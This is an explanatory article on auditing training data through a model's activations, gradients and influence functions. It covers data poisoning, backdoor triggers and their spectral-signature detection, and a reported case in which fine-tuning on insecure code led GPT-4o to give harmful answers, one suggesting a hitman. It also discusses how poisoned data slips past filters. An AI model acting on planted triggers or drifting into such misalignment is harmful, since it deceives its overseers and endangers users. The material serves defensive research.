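# Auditing training data through a model's internal representations

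## What it means to audit training data through a model

Training adjusts a machine-learning model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until its outputs resemble a set of examples called the training data. Auditing this data means checking for examples that would make the model inaccurate or unsafe. Auditors usually read the examples or run software that checks their wording. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also tried putting each example through a model and looking at what happens inside it.

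Language models learn in two main stages. In pretraining, a model picks up general patterns of language and knowledge by predicting the text of an unlabelled corpus, which can run to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than any team could read. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a much smaller set of examples, typically requests paired with answers, to fit it to a task or a style of response. These sets range from a few thousand examples to about a million.

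Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe a fine-tuning set that shows why reading training data may not be enough to audit it. The set held 6,000 coding requests, each answered only with code that had a security hole, without comments or explanation. The researchers had removed every mention of security from the requests. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code in the answer also sets the copy's permissions to 0o777, which lets every user of the machine read, change and run it. Nothing in the set recommends violence or praises tyrants. Yet after training on it, OpenAI's model GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 20% of a selection of questions unrelated to code (one suggested hiring a hitman), while the original model gave none. Training on a similar set with secure code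 did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a class.

A content audit checks the content of training examples, using keyword rules, classifiers, human readers or a language model as judge. A toxicity filter would pass the file-copying function. A security scanner would probably stop it, since loose permissions are a well-known mistake. But somebody has to think of running the scanner, and its warning would be about file permissions and would not mention hitmen. A representation-based audit checks examples by their effects inside a model. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *Follow the Gradient*. They say that data that weakens a model's safety often looks benign, so the auditor needs a signal of how an example changes the model.

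### Four signals

The file-copying function can illustrate all the signals that such audits use.

When the function goes into a language model, each layer turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector, and passes it to the next layer. These vectors are called activations. An auditor might keep the last token's vector at the final layer, or average over all the tokens, and then look for examples whose vectors lie close together. The auditor can also measure how far a vector points in a direction that stands for some trait. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) does this for "evil" and for sycophancy, the habit of flattering the user. The score is the dot product *v · a* of the direction *v* and the activation *a*, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A high score on the "evil" direction would give the auditor a reason to pull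 out the file-copying function, though its text is only about files. These methods need only a forward pass, one run of the example through the network.

The per-example gradient describes what the model would learn from the function. Training lowers a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the example's answer a low probability. The gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly, and a simple training step moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The auditor can compute a second gradient, for an answer that recommends a hitman, and compare the two. If they point in similar directions, a small step that makes the loose permissions more probable also makes the hitman answer more probable. Computing a gradient requires a backward pass, which works back from the loss through the layers. Reddy and colleagues say this normally takes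 about twice as much compute as the forward pass.

A relevance map takes one output of the model and divides the credit for it among the parts of the input. Suppose the model has read the function up to the permission setting and gives 0o777, counted as a single token, a score of 10. The map might credit 6 points to the command that changes permissions, 3 to the name of the copied file and 1 to everything else. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) compare methods of this kind in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. In several of these methods, the token scores add up to the output score, apart from what the network's constant terms absorb. The most common method runs a forward pass and then a backward pass that carries relevance in place of gradients. A map shows what the trained model relies on, but not how training on the example would change the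 model's parameters.

A fixed encoder is a separate, off-the-shelf model that turns texts into vectors, called embeddings, with similar vectors for texts with similar meanings. The embedding of the file-copying function would probably be near those of other functions that handle files, and near that of its secure version, since the two differ so little. The auditor doesn't need the model under audit to compute an embedding. But the embedding is the same whichever model trains on the example, so it can't be used to detect an effect that occurs in one model and not another.

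| Signal | What it describes | Needs the trained model | Needs a backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | The model's internal state while it processes the example | Yes | No |
| Per-example gradient | The change that training on the example would make | Yes | Yes |
| Relevance map | The parts of the input behind one output | Yes | Usually |
| Embedding from a fixed encoder | The example's likeness to other examples | No | No |

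Projecting activations onto a direction is much faster than computing influence functions, which estimate from gradients how the model's output would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. On 1,000 training examples, Kowal and colleagues needed 57 seconds for the projections and 1,161 seconds for the influence functions.

An auditor also cannot simply replace a signal that takes a lot of computation with one that takes little. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve ways of ranking training examples, drawn from gradients, activations, outside encoders and plain word overlap, across 35 fine-tuned models. Rankings from gradients and rankings from encoders were almost uncorrelated. They also measured how often one method's scores correctly predict which of two examples another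 method ranks higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the two methods used different sources of information, only pairings of encoders with word overlap exceeded 65%. The study did not test which ranking is right, but it does mean that success with activations is weak evidence for an audit that uses gradients, and vice versa.

### What the auditor is looking for

Some bad examples come from attackers. The US standards institute, NIST, defines data poisoning in its glossary (2025) as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. A poisoned example is one that the adversary inserted or altered to plant a behaviour, and it can look normal. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test that mixed 100 poisoned examples, all written like ordinary training pairs, with 5,040 benign ones. Anomaly filters and a language-model judge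 checked the mixture, and most configurations found none of the poisoned examples.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In an image classifier the trigger may be a small square of white pixels, and in a language model it may be a single word. According to NIST's glossary, the trigger has to be rare in normal use, because otherwise users would notice. Betley and colleagues made a backdoored version of their insecure-code model, which gave harmful answers only when the user's message contained a particular trigger.

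Other faults arise without an attacker. One is a wrong label, such as a picture of a wolf labelled "dog" or an incorrect sum marked correct. Another is an artefact, a feature that happens to correlate with the right answer in the training data but isn't part of the task. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes one in a widely used image collection, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in a corner. One classifier had learned to rely on the tag, and when the researchers pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier's answer changed to "horse". Artefacts are hard to catch by checking examples one at a time because every label can be correct.

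Value-shaping data, the broadest category, consists of examples that shift a model's dispositions, such as its sycophancy, malice or willingness to refuse a request, whether or not anybody intended the shift. The insecure code belongs in this category. It would also count as poison if an attacker had inserted it, and Reddy and colleagues point out that its effect closely resembles that of a poisoning attack whose examples all look correctly labelled. Examples of the same kind can differ in how strongly they affect a model. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), filtering by influence scores worked better than filtering by a rubric that graded the text of each piece of advice. The most extreme case is subliminal learning, where a trait passes from one model to another through data with no visible connection to it.

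### Targeted and untargeted audits

A targeted audit looks for the training examples that caused a known behaviour. The usual tool is data attribution, which estimates how much each example contributed. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan et al., 2025) defines an attribution method as a function that takes the training set, the model's parameters, and a reference set of outputs that show the behaviour, and returns a score for each training example. For the insecure-code model, the reference set would contain the hitman answer and others like it. Kowal and colleagues instead attribute the activation of a trait direction, so the auditor can specify "sycophancy" without relying on the wording of one sycophantic reply.

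In an untargeted audit, the auditor has no reference set and looks for examples, or groups of examples, that stand out. Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the relevance maps of the horse pictures without specifying in advance what they were looking for, and the pictures with source tags formed their own clusters.

The distinction matters most for backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally without the trigger, so an auditor who does not know the trigger may never collect a bad answer to put in the reference set. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes an auditor in this position, with neither the poisoned examples nor an input that sets off the attack. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) gives some indication of how much harder this makes auditing, although its experiments were on auditing trained models, not data. When the planted attitude was always active, a judge model using direct questioning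 reported that something was wrong in 100% of evaluations, compared with 30% for a clean model. The same questioning was substantially less effective on backdoored models.

Untargeted audits avoid this problem but depend on the bad examples being unusual in the signal the auditor reads. Reddy and colleagues note that the well-known activation-based detectors suit poisoned examples that share a label and form a separate cluster. The insecure code has no trigger, and the harm it causes occurs outside coding.

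Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider it more tractable to search for the data behind a specified behaviour, because the list of catastrophic behaviours may be short. As a middle course, an auditor could test each behaviour on that list in turn, such as writing insecure code or favouring a foreign government. This works only if the real behaviour is on the list and an instance of it without the trigger still resembles the poisoned examples closely enough for attribution to find them.

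### How to score an audit

Most audits rank training examples from most to least suspicious. Suppose an auditor ranks the mixture of 100 poisoned and 5,040 benign examples, reads the top 50, and finds 30 poisoned ones. Precision among the top *k* is the share of the first *k* examples that are bad, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. Recall is the share of all the bad examples that the audit caught, here 30 out of 100, or 30%. Picking at random would give a precision of about 2%, so the ranking is good, but the audit still missed 70 poisoned examples.

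Even very high recall may not be enough in a large corpus. Banerjee and Aarne start from a finding that 250 poisoned documents, about 287,000 tokens, can plant a backdoor. To get that many past a filter with 99.9% recall, an attacker would have to submit a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens. That is 0.00029% of a corpus of 100 trillion tokens.

ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a ranking in one number. The curve plots the share of bad examples caught against the share of good examples wrongly flagged as the auditor lowers the threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Suppose two bad examples score 9 and 4, and three good ones score 6, 3 and 1. The bad example scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all but 4 against 6), so the AUC is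 5/6, or about 0.83. A random ranking would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect one would give 1.0. Reddy and colleagues ranked insecure and secure code by how well each example's gradient matched those of the fine-tuned model's own harmful answers. The AUC was 0.865 for a Mistral model and 0.604 for a Qwen model, which means that for Qwen the secure example was ranked as more suspicious in about four pairs out of ten.

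A high AUC can also make an audit look better than it is when bad examples are rare. Jiao and colleagues hide fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 benign ones. If there were 100, a score that caught 90 of them while flagging 5% of the benign examples could have an AUC above 0.9. But the auditor would have to deal with 590 flagged examples, 500 of them harmless, which is a precision of 15%.

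### Kinds of evidence

Theory can establish when an audit must succeed and when it cannot, under assumptions that real data may violate. Audits of existing datasets find real faults, and a person can confirm each one, so precision is easy to check. Recall is harder to check because nobody has a full list of the faults. Researchers who plant backdoors know which examples they poisoned, so they can measure both precision and recall, but only for the kinds of poison they chose.

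Retraining can test whether the examples an audit ranks highest caused the behaviour, by removing them, training again, and checking whether the behaviour goes away. Jiao and colleagues note that even approximate versions of the most thorough test take hundreds of training runs, which limits it to small models. Single removals are feasible in fine-tuning experiments, which also suit value-shaping data, where a label of "good" or "bad" can be too crude. Kowal and colleagues found that some examples labelled as misaligned raised a model's trait score more than others did, so an audit that matches the labels imperfectly can still identify the data that most affects the model. Runs on pretraining corpora show what resources an audit needs at full scale and what it finds, but retraining a large model to check each finding is rarely practical.

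It helps to compare any of these with a content audit of the same data. Jiao and colleagues found that in some applications an ordinary language-model classifier matched or beat the attribution methods.

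## Theory: how the effect of one training example is estimated

The most direct way to measure a training example's effect on a model is leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model again without that example and comparing the results. This would take 6,000 fine-tuning runs for the 6,000 insecure-code examples, and it is infeasible for a pretraining corpus. Influence functions estimate the effect from the existing model, without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s for small models, where they usually work well, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. Researchers still dispute how far to trust them in deep learning, partly because they disagree about what influence functions measure.

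### Deriving the influence function

Write J(θ) for the average loss over N training examples when the model has parameters θ, and suppose that training has found the parameters that make J as small as possible. Now give one example, z, slightly less weight by subtracting ε times its loss, L(z, θ). Setting ε to 1/N removes the example altogether. The new best parameters, θ(ε), minimize

J(θ) − ε L(z, θ).

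At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

∇J(θ(ε)) − ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Next, differentiate this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0. The term ∇J changes only because the parameters move, and it changes at the rate H · dθ/dε, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. The other term contributes −g, where g is the gradient of the loss on z at the trained parameters. That leaves H · dθ/dε = g, or

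dθ/dε = H⁻¹g.

Removing the example therefore moves the parameters by about (1/N) H⁻¹g. But an auditor wants to know about a behaviour, not about parameters. So the auditor picks a number that measures the behaviour, such as the loss on the hitman answer or the activation along a trait direction, and computes its gradient, q. The usual name for the output under investigation is the query. By the chain rule, removing z changes the number by about

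(1/N) q · H⁻¹g.

The training gradient g points in the direction that raises the loss on z fastest. Having z in the training set penalises movement in that direction, and removing z removes the penalty. The query gradient q describes how strongly the behaviour depends on each parameter. If the result for the hitman answer is positive, the file-copying function supported that answer, because removing the function from the training set would raise the loss on the answer and so make it less probable.

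The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. Suppose a model has two parameters, the training loss has a curvature of 100 along the first and 1 along the second, and the gradient g of the example's loss is (1, 1). Then H⁻¹g is (0.01, 1). Removing the example moves the second parameter a hundred times as far as the first, because changing the first would raise the loss on the other examples much more.

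### A small example: the mean of four numbers

Suppose the training set is the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model is a single parameter θ with the loss ½(θ − x)² on each number x. The average loss is lowest at the mean, θ = 4. Without the 10, it is lowest at θ = 2, so removing the 10 and retraining changes θ by −2.

The influence function uses the gradient of the loss on the 10, which is θ − x = 4 − 10 = −6, and the Hessian of the average loss, which is 1. The query is θ itself, so q = 1. The predicted change is ¼ × (−6) = −1.5, which has the right sign but is a quarter too small in magnitude.

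The influence estimate is −1.5 rather than −2 because it uses the Hessian of all four numbers. Each number adds 1 to the total curvature, so the formula in effect divides −6 by 4. Removing the 10 leaves a curvature of 3, and −6/3 is −2. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects the estimate for the curvature lost with the removed example. For simple models such as logistic regression, the correction amounts to dividing the influence by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage. Here h is the example's share of the curvature, ¼, and −1.5 divided by ¾ is −2.

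The correction would be negligible in a set of a million numbers. It matters when a model has at least about as many parameters as training examples, because one example can then supply much of the curvature in some direction. Rubinstein and Hopkins trained logistic regression classifiers on images, emails and sounds, and removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. The plain influence function typically underestimated the effect, while the rescaled version was close to the true value. They found the same when they added a mislabelled picture, such as a car labelled "truck", and predicted the effect of removing it. The underestimate can distort an audit's ranking because leverage differs between examples, so a poisoned example with high leverage can end up too far down the list. A uniform underestimate would leave the ranking unchanged.

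The effect of removing a group is harder to estimate. A group's influence is the sum of its members' influences. For removing both the 3 and the 10, this sum is ¼ × (1 − 6) = −1.25. The mean of the remaining numbers, 1 and 2, is 1.5, so the true change is −2.5, twice as large. Rescaling each number separately gives about −1.67, which is closer but still well short.

Leave-one-out retraining can miss the effect of a group of examples, so even an exact estimate of its results would be an imperfect audit. If an attacker plants 250 near-identical documents, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, because the other 249 teach the same behaviour. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) lists missed group effects among the reasons researchers have begun to doubt leave-one-out retraining as a standard, along with its heavy dependence on the randomness of training.

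### Why the derivation fails in neural networks

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that the model is exactly at it, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. These conditions all hold for squared loss on four numbers, but usually not for neural networks. A network with more parameters than training examples has many equally good minima, joined by directions in which the loss is flat. The Hessian then has zero curvature in some directions, and inverting it means dividing by zero. In other directions the curvature may be negative, which reverses the sign of the estimate. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, to save compute or avoid overfitting, so the gradient isn't zero and the first step of the derivation is wrong.

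It is also impossible in practice to store the Hessian of a model with a billion parameters, let alone invert it, because the matrix has a billion times a billion entries.

Two standard changes make the formula computable. The first, damping, adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction so that no direction has zero curvature. The second replaces the true Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters. The curvature of the Gauss-Newton Hessian is never negative if the loss is convex in the outputs, as the usual losses are.

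### What practical influence functions estimate

These repairs change the quantity that the formula estimates. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) split the difference between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts and measured each. Three parts dominated on every task. First, retraining normally starts from random parameters, while an influence function describes small movements around the trained ones, so in a network with many minima the two can end in different places. Second, damping penalizes movement away from the trained parameters. Third, if the original training stopped early, retraining also lets the model keep learning from all the other examples, which is unrelated to the removal. The other two parts, the errors from approximating a curve with a straight line and from solving the equations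 inexactly, were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

Bae and colleagues then defined a quantity that practical influence functions do approximate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the set of parameters that minimizes

average of D(new output, trained model's output) − (1/N) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²,

where θₛ are the parameters at which training stopped. The term with D keeps the model's outputs on the training set close to what they were. The middle term rewards a high loss on z, and the last term keeps the parameters close to θₛ. D is the Bregman divergence: the loss at the new output, minus the loss at the old output, minus what a straight line from the old output would predict. For squared loss ½(y − t)² this comes to ½(y − yₛ)², where yₛ is the old output, so the correct answer t drops out and only the distance from the old output counts.

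*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that the two penalty terms, for changed outputs and for changed parameters, are never negative and are both zero at θₛ. The point where training stopped is therefore an exact minimum before z loses any weight, so the derivation holds without the awkward conditions.

Bae and colleagues compared the change in test loss predicted by influence functions with the change obtained in three other ways, using five networks trained on handwritten digits. The table gives the correlations.

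| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron with two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each network's figures rest on only 20 removed examples, so the individual correlations with retraining are uncertain, but the contrast with the PBRF holds in every row. Some of the agreement with the PBRF is by design. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which uses influence functions to build steering directions, describes the damped Gauss-Newton formula as the exact influence for the PBRF, a result it credits to Bae and colleagues. The high correlations show that the straight-line approximation holds up, but not that the PBRF is what an auditor needs.

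Roger (2023), in *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out*, asked what influence functions are good for in that case. He found almost no outside evidence that they reveal anything about a network's behaviour, apart from results that look reasonable and a test on wrong labels. In that test, 10% of the labels in a set of handwritten digits were wrong, and each example was scored by its influence on its own loss. The 10% of examples with the highest scores included about 60% of the mislabelled ones, compared with 10% expected by chance. This self-influence score needs no query, so it also suits untargeted audits. Otherwise, Roger saw influence functions mainly as a way to generate hypotheses about which dataset changes would alter a model's behaviour, to be checked by retraining.

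In the replies to *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out*, one commenter supported influence functions by citing a prediction that had come true. Influence estimates for large language models fall to almost zero when a training text mentions the key phrases in the opposite order, and a separate experiment had found that models trained on "A is B" do not learn "B is A". Another commenter objected that learning an example and later unlearning it is not the same as never having learned it. This objection seems right, and it matters for audits because a developer who deletes suspicious data before the next training run wants to know how the model would turn out without ever seeing that data. Roger later added a result showing that one kind of influence function did predict how models behaved after training on random halves of a dataset.

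A reader of *Influence functions*, an online explainer of the method, raised the same doubt about the PBRF. *Influence functions* answers that the estimate can still show what kind of information a model takes from data like the example, but would miss data that triggered a sudden change early in training. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) also expect their estimates in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* to miss the formation of complex circuits and large reorganizations of a model's internal representations.

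### Cheaper substitutes for the Hessian

Even with damping, the Gauss-Newton Hessian of a large model is too big to invert, so every practical method replaces it with something smaller.

The simplest option is to leave out the Hessian, so that the score is q · g, the dot product of the two gradients, as in the comparison between the file-copying function and the hitman answer. TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, multiplies such dot products by the learning rate (which sets the size of the training steps) and adds them up over several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Without the Hessian, a score can be high merely because both gradients are large in a direction that affects everything the model does. In the two-parameter example, q · g would count both parameters equally, although the rest of the data constrains one of them a hundred times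 more strongly. According to *Steering by Influence*, the curvature correction favours influence specific to a concept over directions that disturb the model broadly. Many implementations also scale every gradient to length one, as Sindlinger and colleagues do, so that a few very large gradients don't dominate the ranking.

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps part of the Hessian. It ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block of curvature per layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a trillion entries. In an example's gradient, the entry for each weight is the activation coming into it times the gradient at the output it feeds. If activations and output gradients are statistically independent, the block factors into two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, one for each. Together they have two million entries, and inverting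 them gives the inverse of the whole block.

The independence assumption is false in general, and EK-FAC partly corrects for it. It keeps the directions that the two small matrices define but measures how much the gradients actually vary along each one, which takes another pass over the training data. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compute influence functions for language models with up to 52 billion parameters, where the previous record was 300 million, though the calculation covered only some of each model's layers. The estimates agreed with the PBRF about as well as those of the older iterative methods and took orders of magnitude less time to compute. The correction may not be worth the extra computation, since Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear benefit from it and used plain K-FAC.

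TRAK shrinks the gradients instead. One gradient of a billion-parameter model takes up about 4 gigabytes, so a million of them would fill 4 petabytes. TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix that reduces it to, say, 4,000 numbers, so the million gradients fit into 16 gigabytes. Random projections like this roughly preserve dot products, so similar gradients stay similar. At this size, TRAK can invert a matrix of the correlations between gradients, which it uses in place of the Hessian. It then averages the scores over several models or checkpoints to reduce noise. Later methods for pretraining corpora, such as TrackStar, LoGra and LoRIF, also combine compressed gradients with a curvature correction.

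### Differentiating through the training run

All of these methods start from the finished model and infer what training must have done. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead goes back through the training run. It treats the trained model's output as a function of N weights, one for each training example, all equal to 1 in the original run. The influence of an example is the derivative of the output with respect to that example's weight. Since training is a sequence of arithmetic operations, a computer can calculate this derivative exactly by applying the chain rule backwards from the last training step to the first. The calculation doesn't require the model to be at a minimum of the loss, and it doesn't use an inverse Hessian.

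To illustrate with the four numbers, gradient descent starts at θ = 0 and takes two steps with a learning rate of ½. The first step moves θ to 2 and the second moves it to 3, short of the minimum at 4. The influence of the 10 on the final value is calculated backward from the last step. In that step, θ starts at 2, so the gradient from the 10 is 2 − 10 = −8, and its weight contributes ½ × ¼ × 8 = 1 to the final value. In the first step, θ starts at 0, and the weight contributes ½ × ¼ × 10 = 1.25. The last step halves the effect of this earlier contribution because it moves θ halfway to the mean, so only 0.625 remains. The total is 1.625, so the predicted effect of removing the 10 is −1.625. Rerunning both steps with the 10's weight set to zero changes the final value by about −1.78. The prediction differs because it is a straight-line estimate, even though the derivative it uses is exact.

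In a real model, REPLAY, the algorithm behind MAGIC, has to recover the model's state at every training step in reverse order. It saves a small number of these states and recomputes the others. One pass backward through training, called a replay, gives the influence of every training example on one query and takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a single query on a small image classifier, a replay took 15 minutes on one GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But TRAK and EK-FAC need hardly any more compute for additional queries, whereas MAGIC needs a separate replay for each one.

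In exchange, MAGIC predicts the effect of removing small random subsets of the training data almost perfectly. Ilyas and Engstrom also fix the initial parameters and the order of the data, so the prediction is about the model in question rather than the average model that the same recipe would produce. An auditor investigating one model should want this. The main restriction is that the outcome of training has to change smoothly as the weights change, which it doesn't in many standard training recipes. A few hundred steps of ordinary training beforehand can be enough to make it do so, but the method then can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

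### Sharing replays among queries

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed when there are many queries. Suppose an auditor has collected 500 bad answers. The influences of the training examples on these answers form a matrix with one row for each answer and one column for each example, and MAGIC requires a replay for every row. Because differentiation is linear, a replay that starts from a weighted sum of the 500 query gradients returns the same weighted sum of the 500 rows. An auditor who only wants to know which examples influenced the bad answers as a group can therefore add up the query gradients and run one replay.

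The two methods in the paper, MAGE and SPELL, estimate the rows separately. They run a limited number of replays on different weighted sums and approximate each row by the closest combination of the results. Finding that combination requires the overlap between each unknown row and each result. One pass forwards through training after every replay gives these overlaps for all the queries at once.

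The methods differ in which sums they measure. MAGE chooses the directions in which the query gradients are largest overall, to reproduce the whole matrix as accurately as possible, so queries with large influences affect the choice most. SPELL weights queries equally by dividing each by an estimate of the length of its row, which it updates after each replay. It is designed to achieve a high linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in a model's output after retraining without random subsets of its data.

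With 50 replays for 500 queries, SPELL had an LDS of 0.34 on an image classifier and 0.39 on a small language model when 1% of the data was missing. Running a replay for every query, which takes ten times as many replays, gave 0.91 and above 0.99, so SPELL's scores were less than half as high. SPELL still had the highest LDS of the methods that need less compute than a replay for every query. MAGE reproduced the matrix much more accurately than SPELL on the image classifier, but its LDS was only 0.24.

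Replays also require the auditor to know the query before starting. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, proposes doing the heavy computation during training and choosing the query later, which would suit a developer who discovers a strange behaviour after release. The method runs training many times, each time making small random changes to the weights of all the examples, and tracks how the parameters respond, including the curvature that a linear estimate ignores. Given a query and a small set of examples, it then predicts what the query's value would be if the model had been trained without them. For an error of size ε, this takes roughly 1/ε² times the compute of ordinary training, ignoring logarithmic factors, so an error of 0.1 would take on the order of a hundred times the compute.

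Gunn argues that more computation can't fix methods that add up individual influences, because the adding itself causes the error. Such methods may predict the effect of removing random examples well, but poorly predict the effect of removing many closely related examples, such as a batch of poisoned ones. His own scheme is provably accurate if the model's output isn't too sensitive to changes in the data. So far he has checked this condition only in minimal experiments with microgpt, a very small language model, so whether it holds for large models is unknown.

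### Errors along the training path

A family of methods between TracIn and MAGIC follows the path of training but simplifies each step. One of them, SGD-influence, estimates the effect of leaving an example out of the single training step that used it. It multiplies the example's gradient by the learning rate η, then by a factor (I − ηH) for each later step, and finally by the query gradient. Here I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian at that later step. Each factor describes how much of the change caused by leaving the example out remains after the step. In the example with four numbers, the factor was 1 − ½ × 1 = ½.

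*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared such estimates with the results of retraining without the example at that step. One large source of error was that the formula assumes plain gradient descent, while developers train almost all modern models with AdamW. AdamW sets the size of each step using running averages of past gradients and of their squares, so leaving out an example changes these averages and therefore the later steps. The paper's version of the formula for AdamW raised the rank correlation with retraining from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2 at one learning rate, and from 0.33 to 0.67 for a Llama model with a billion parameters. MAGIC avoids this mismatch because it differentiates whatever update rule the training run used.

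Most of the remaining error comes from the straight-line approximation at each step. This error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the example and the end of training. For the same Llama model, raising the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 6 × 10⁻⁶ cut the correlation from 0.67 to 0.28, even with the corrected formula. In small image classifiers, the estimates ranked examples from near the end of training almost perfectly, but ranked earlier examples much less reliably. An audit by these methods is more trustworthy for a short fine-tuning run with a low learning rate than for a long run, and within one run it is more likely to misjudge poisoned examples from early in training. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining. Its estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the true error in their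 small image classifiers, so an auditor could use it to find the scores that most need checking.

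## Theory: when poisoned examples can be told apart

An auditor who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger has no query for an influence function, and can find the poisoned examples only if they differ detectably from the clean ones. There is some reason to expect this in a classifier, because the trigger that makes the backdoor work also makes the poisoned examples similar to one another inside the network.

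### Why a backdoor leaves a trace

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) poisoned CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with ten labels and 5,000 training pictures per label. In one attack they put a grey pixel on 500 pictures of planes, labelled them "bird" and added them to the training set. The trained network classified about 90% of new planes with the pixel as birds, while its accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed normal, at 92%.

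A doctored picture of a plane still looks like a plane, so the network can learn its "bird" label only by memorising the picture or by using the added pixel. The pixel is a tiny part of the input, but it predicts the label in all 500 doctored pictures, so training strengthens the features that respond to it. By the later layers, the representations of the doctored planes share a large component that those of real birds lack. When Tran and colleagues ran their detector on the raw pixels instead, the signal was too weak to find.

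A model can learn a backdoor only if it has spare capacity. Suppose the top-left pixel is black, with value 0, in every clean picture of a handwritten digit. A linear classifier's weight on that pixel then doesn't affect how it classifies clean pictures. An attacker can exploit this by whitening the pixel in some training pictures and labelling them all "7". Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, call this spare capacity "memorization capacity" and define it as the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs that a type of model can label in any way while still classifying ordinary inputs correctly. They prove that a backdoor attack exists if this capacity is at least one for inputs that carry a permitted trigger, and that none exists if it is zero. The capacity is at least *d − s* for a linear classifier with *d* inputs whose clean data vary in only *s* dimensions,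 and it is almost certainly high for large neural networks.

### The spectral-signature method

The method of Tran and colleagues looks for the shared component in seven steps:

1. Train the network on the whole training set, including any poison.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record a representation of each, the vector of its activations at a late layer.
3. Centre the vectors by subtracting their average from each of them.
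4. Find the top singular vector *v*, the direction along which the centred vectors vary most.
5. Score each example by the square of the dot product of its centred vector with *v*.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the most poisoned examples the auditor thinks there could be.
7. Do the same for every other label, then retrain the network from scratch on what remains.

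The square is there because *v* and −*v* describe the same direction, so the poisoned examples may lie at either end. In the attack with the planes, the poison raised the largest singular value for the "bird" class, which measures the spread along *v*, from 1,194 to 1,613. The second-largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207.

The auditor doesn't know which label the attacker chose, so the method removes examples from every class. With an assumed maximum of 250 poisoned pictures, it removes 375 from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. At least 3,500 of these 3,750 pictures are clean, so the precision is under 7%. A developer with plenty of data can do without them, but an investigator who wants to know what somebody planted would have to look through many clean pictures.

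The method also doesn't establish whether a class contains any poison. Every class has a direction of greatest variation, and some examples must score highest along it. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which studies medical images, describes the same problem in activation clustering, a related method that splits each class into two clusters and treats the smaller one as possibly poisoned. Even a clean class yields a smaller cluster, so the paper's detector flags that cluster only if it makes up at most 35% of the class. The detector also replaces raw spectral scores with ranks within each class, because scores from different classes are not comparable.

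### How far apart the groups must be

Tran and colleagues give a condition under which the method must work. Let ε be the poisoned fraction of a class. They define the clean and poisoned groups as ε-spectrally separable if some threshold *t* divides them along *v*: less than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie further than *t* from the overall mean, and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned ones lie closer. Their lemma assumes that ε is below ½ and that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. The groups are then separable if the distance *D* between their means satisfies

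*D*² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

This version assumes the auditor knows the two distributions exactly. For a finite sample, the 6 becomes a 10, and the number of examples needed grows roughly as the number of activations divided by ε.

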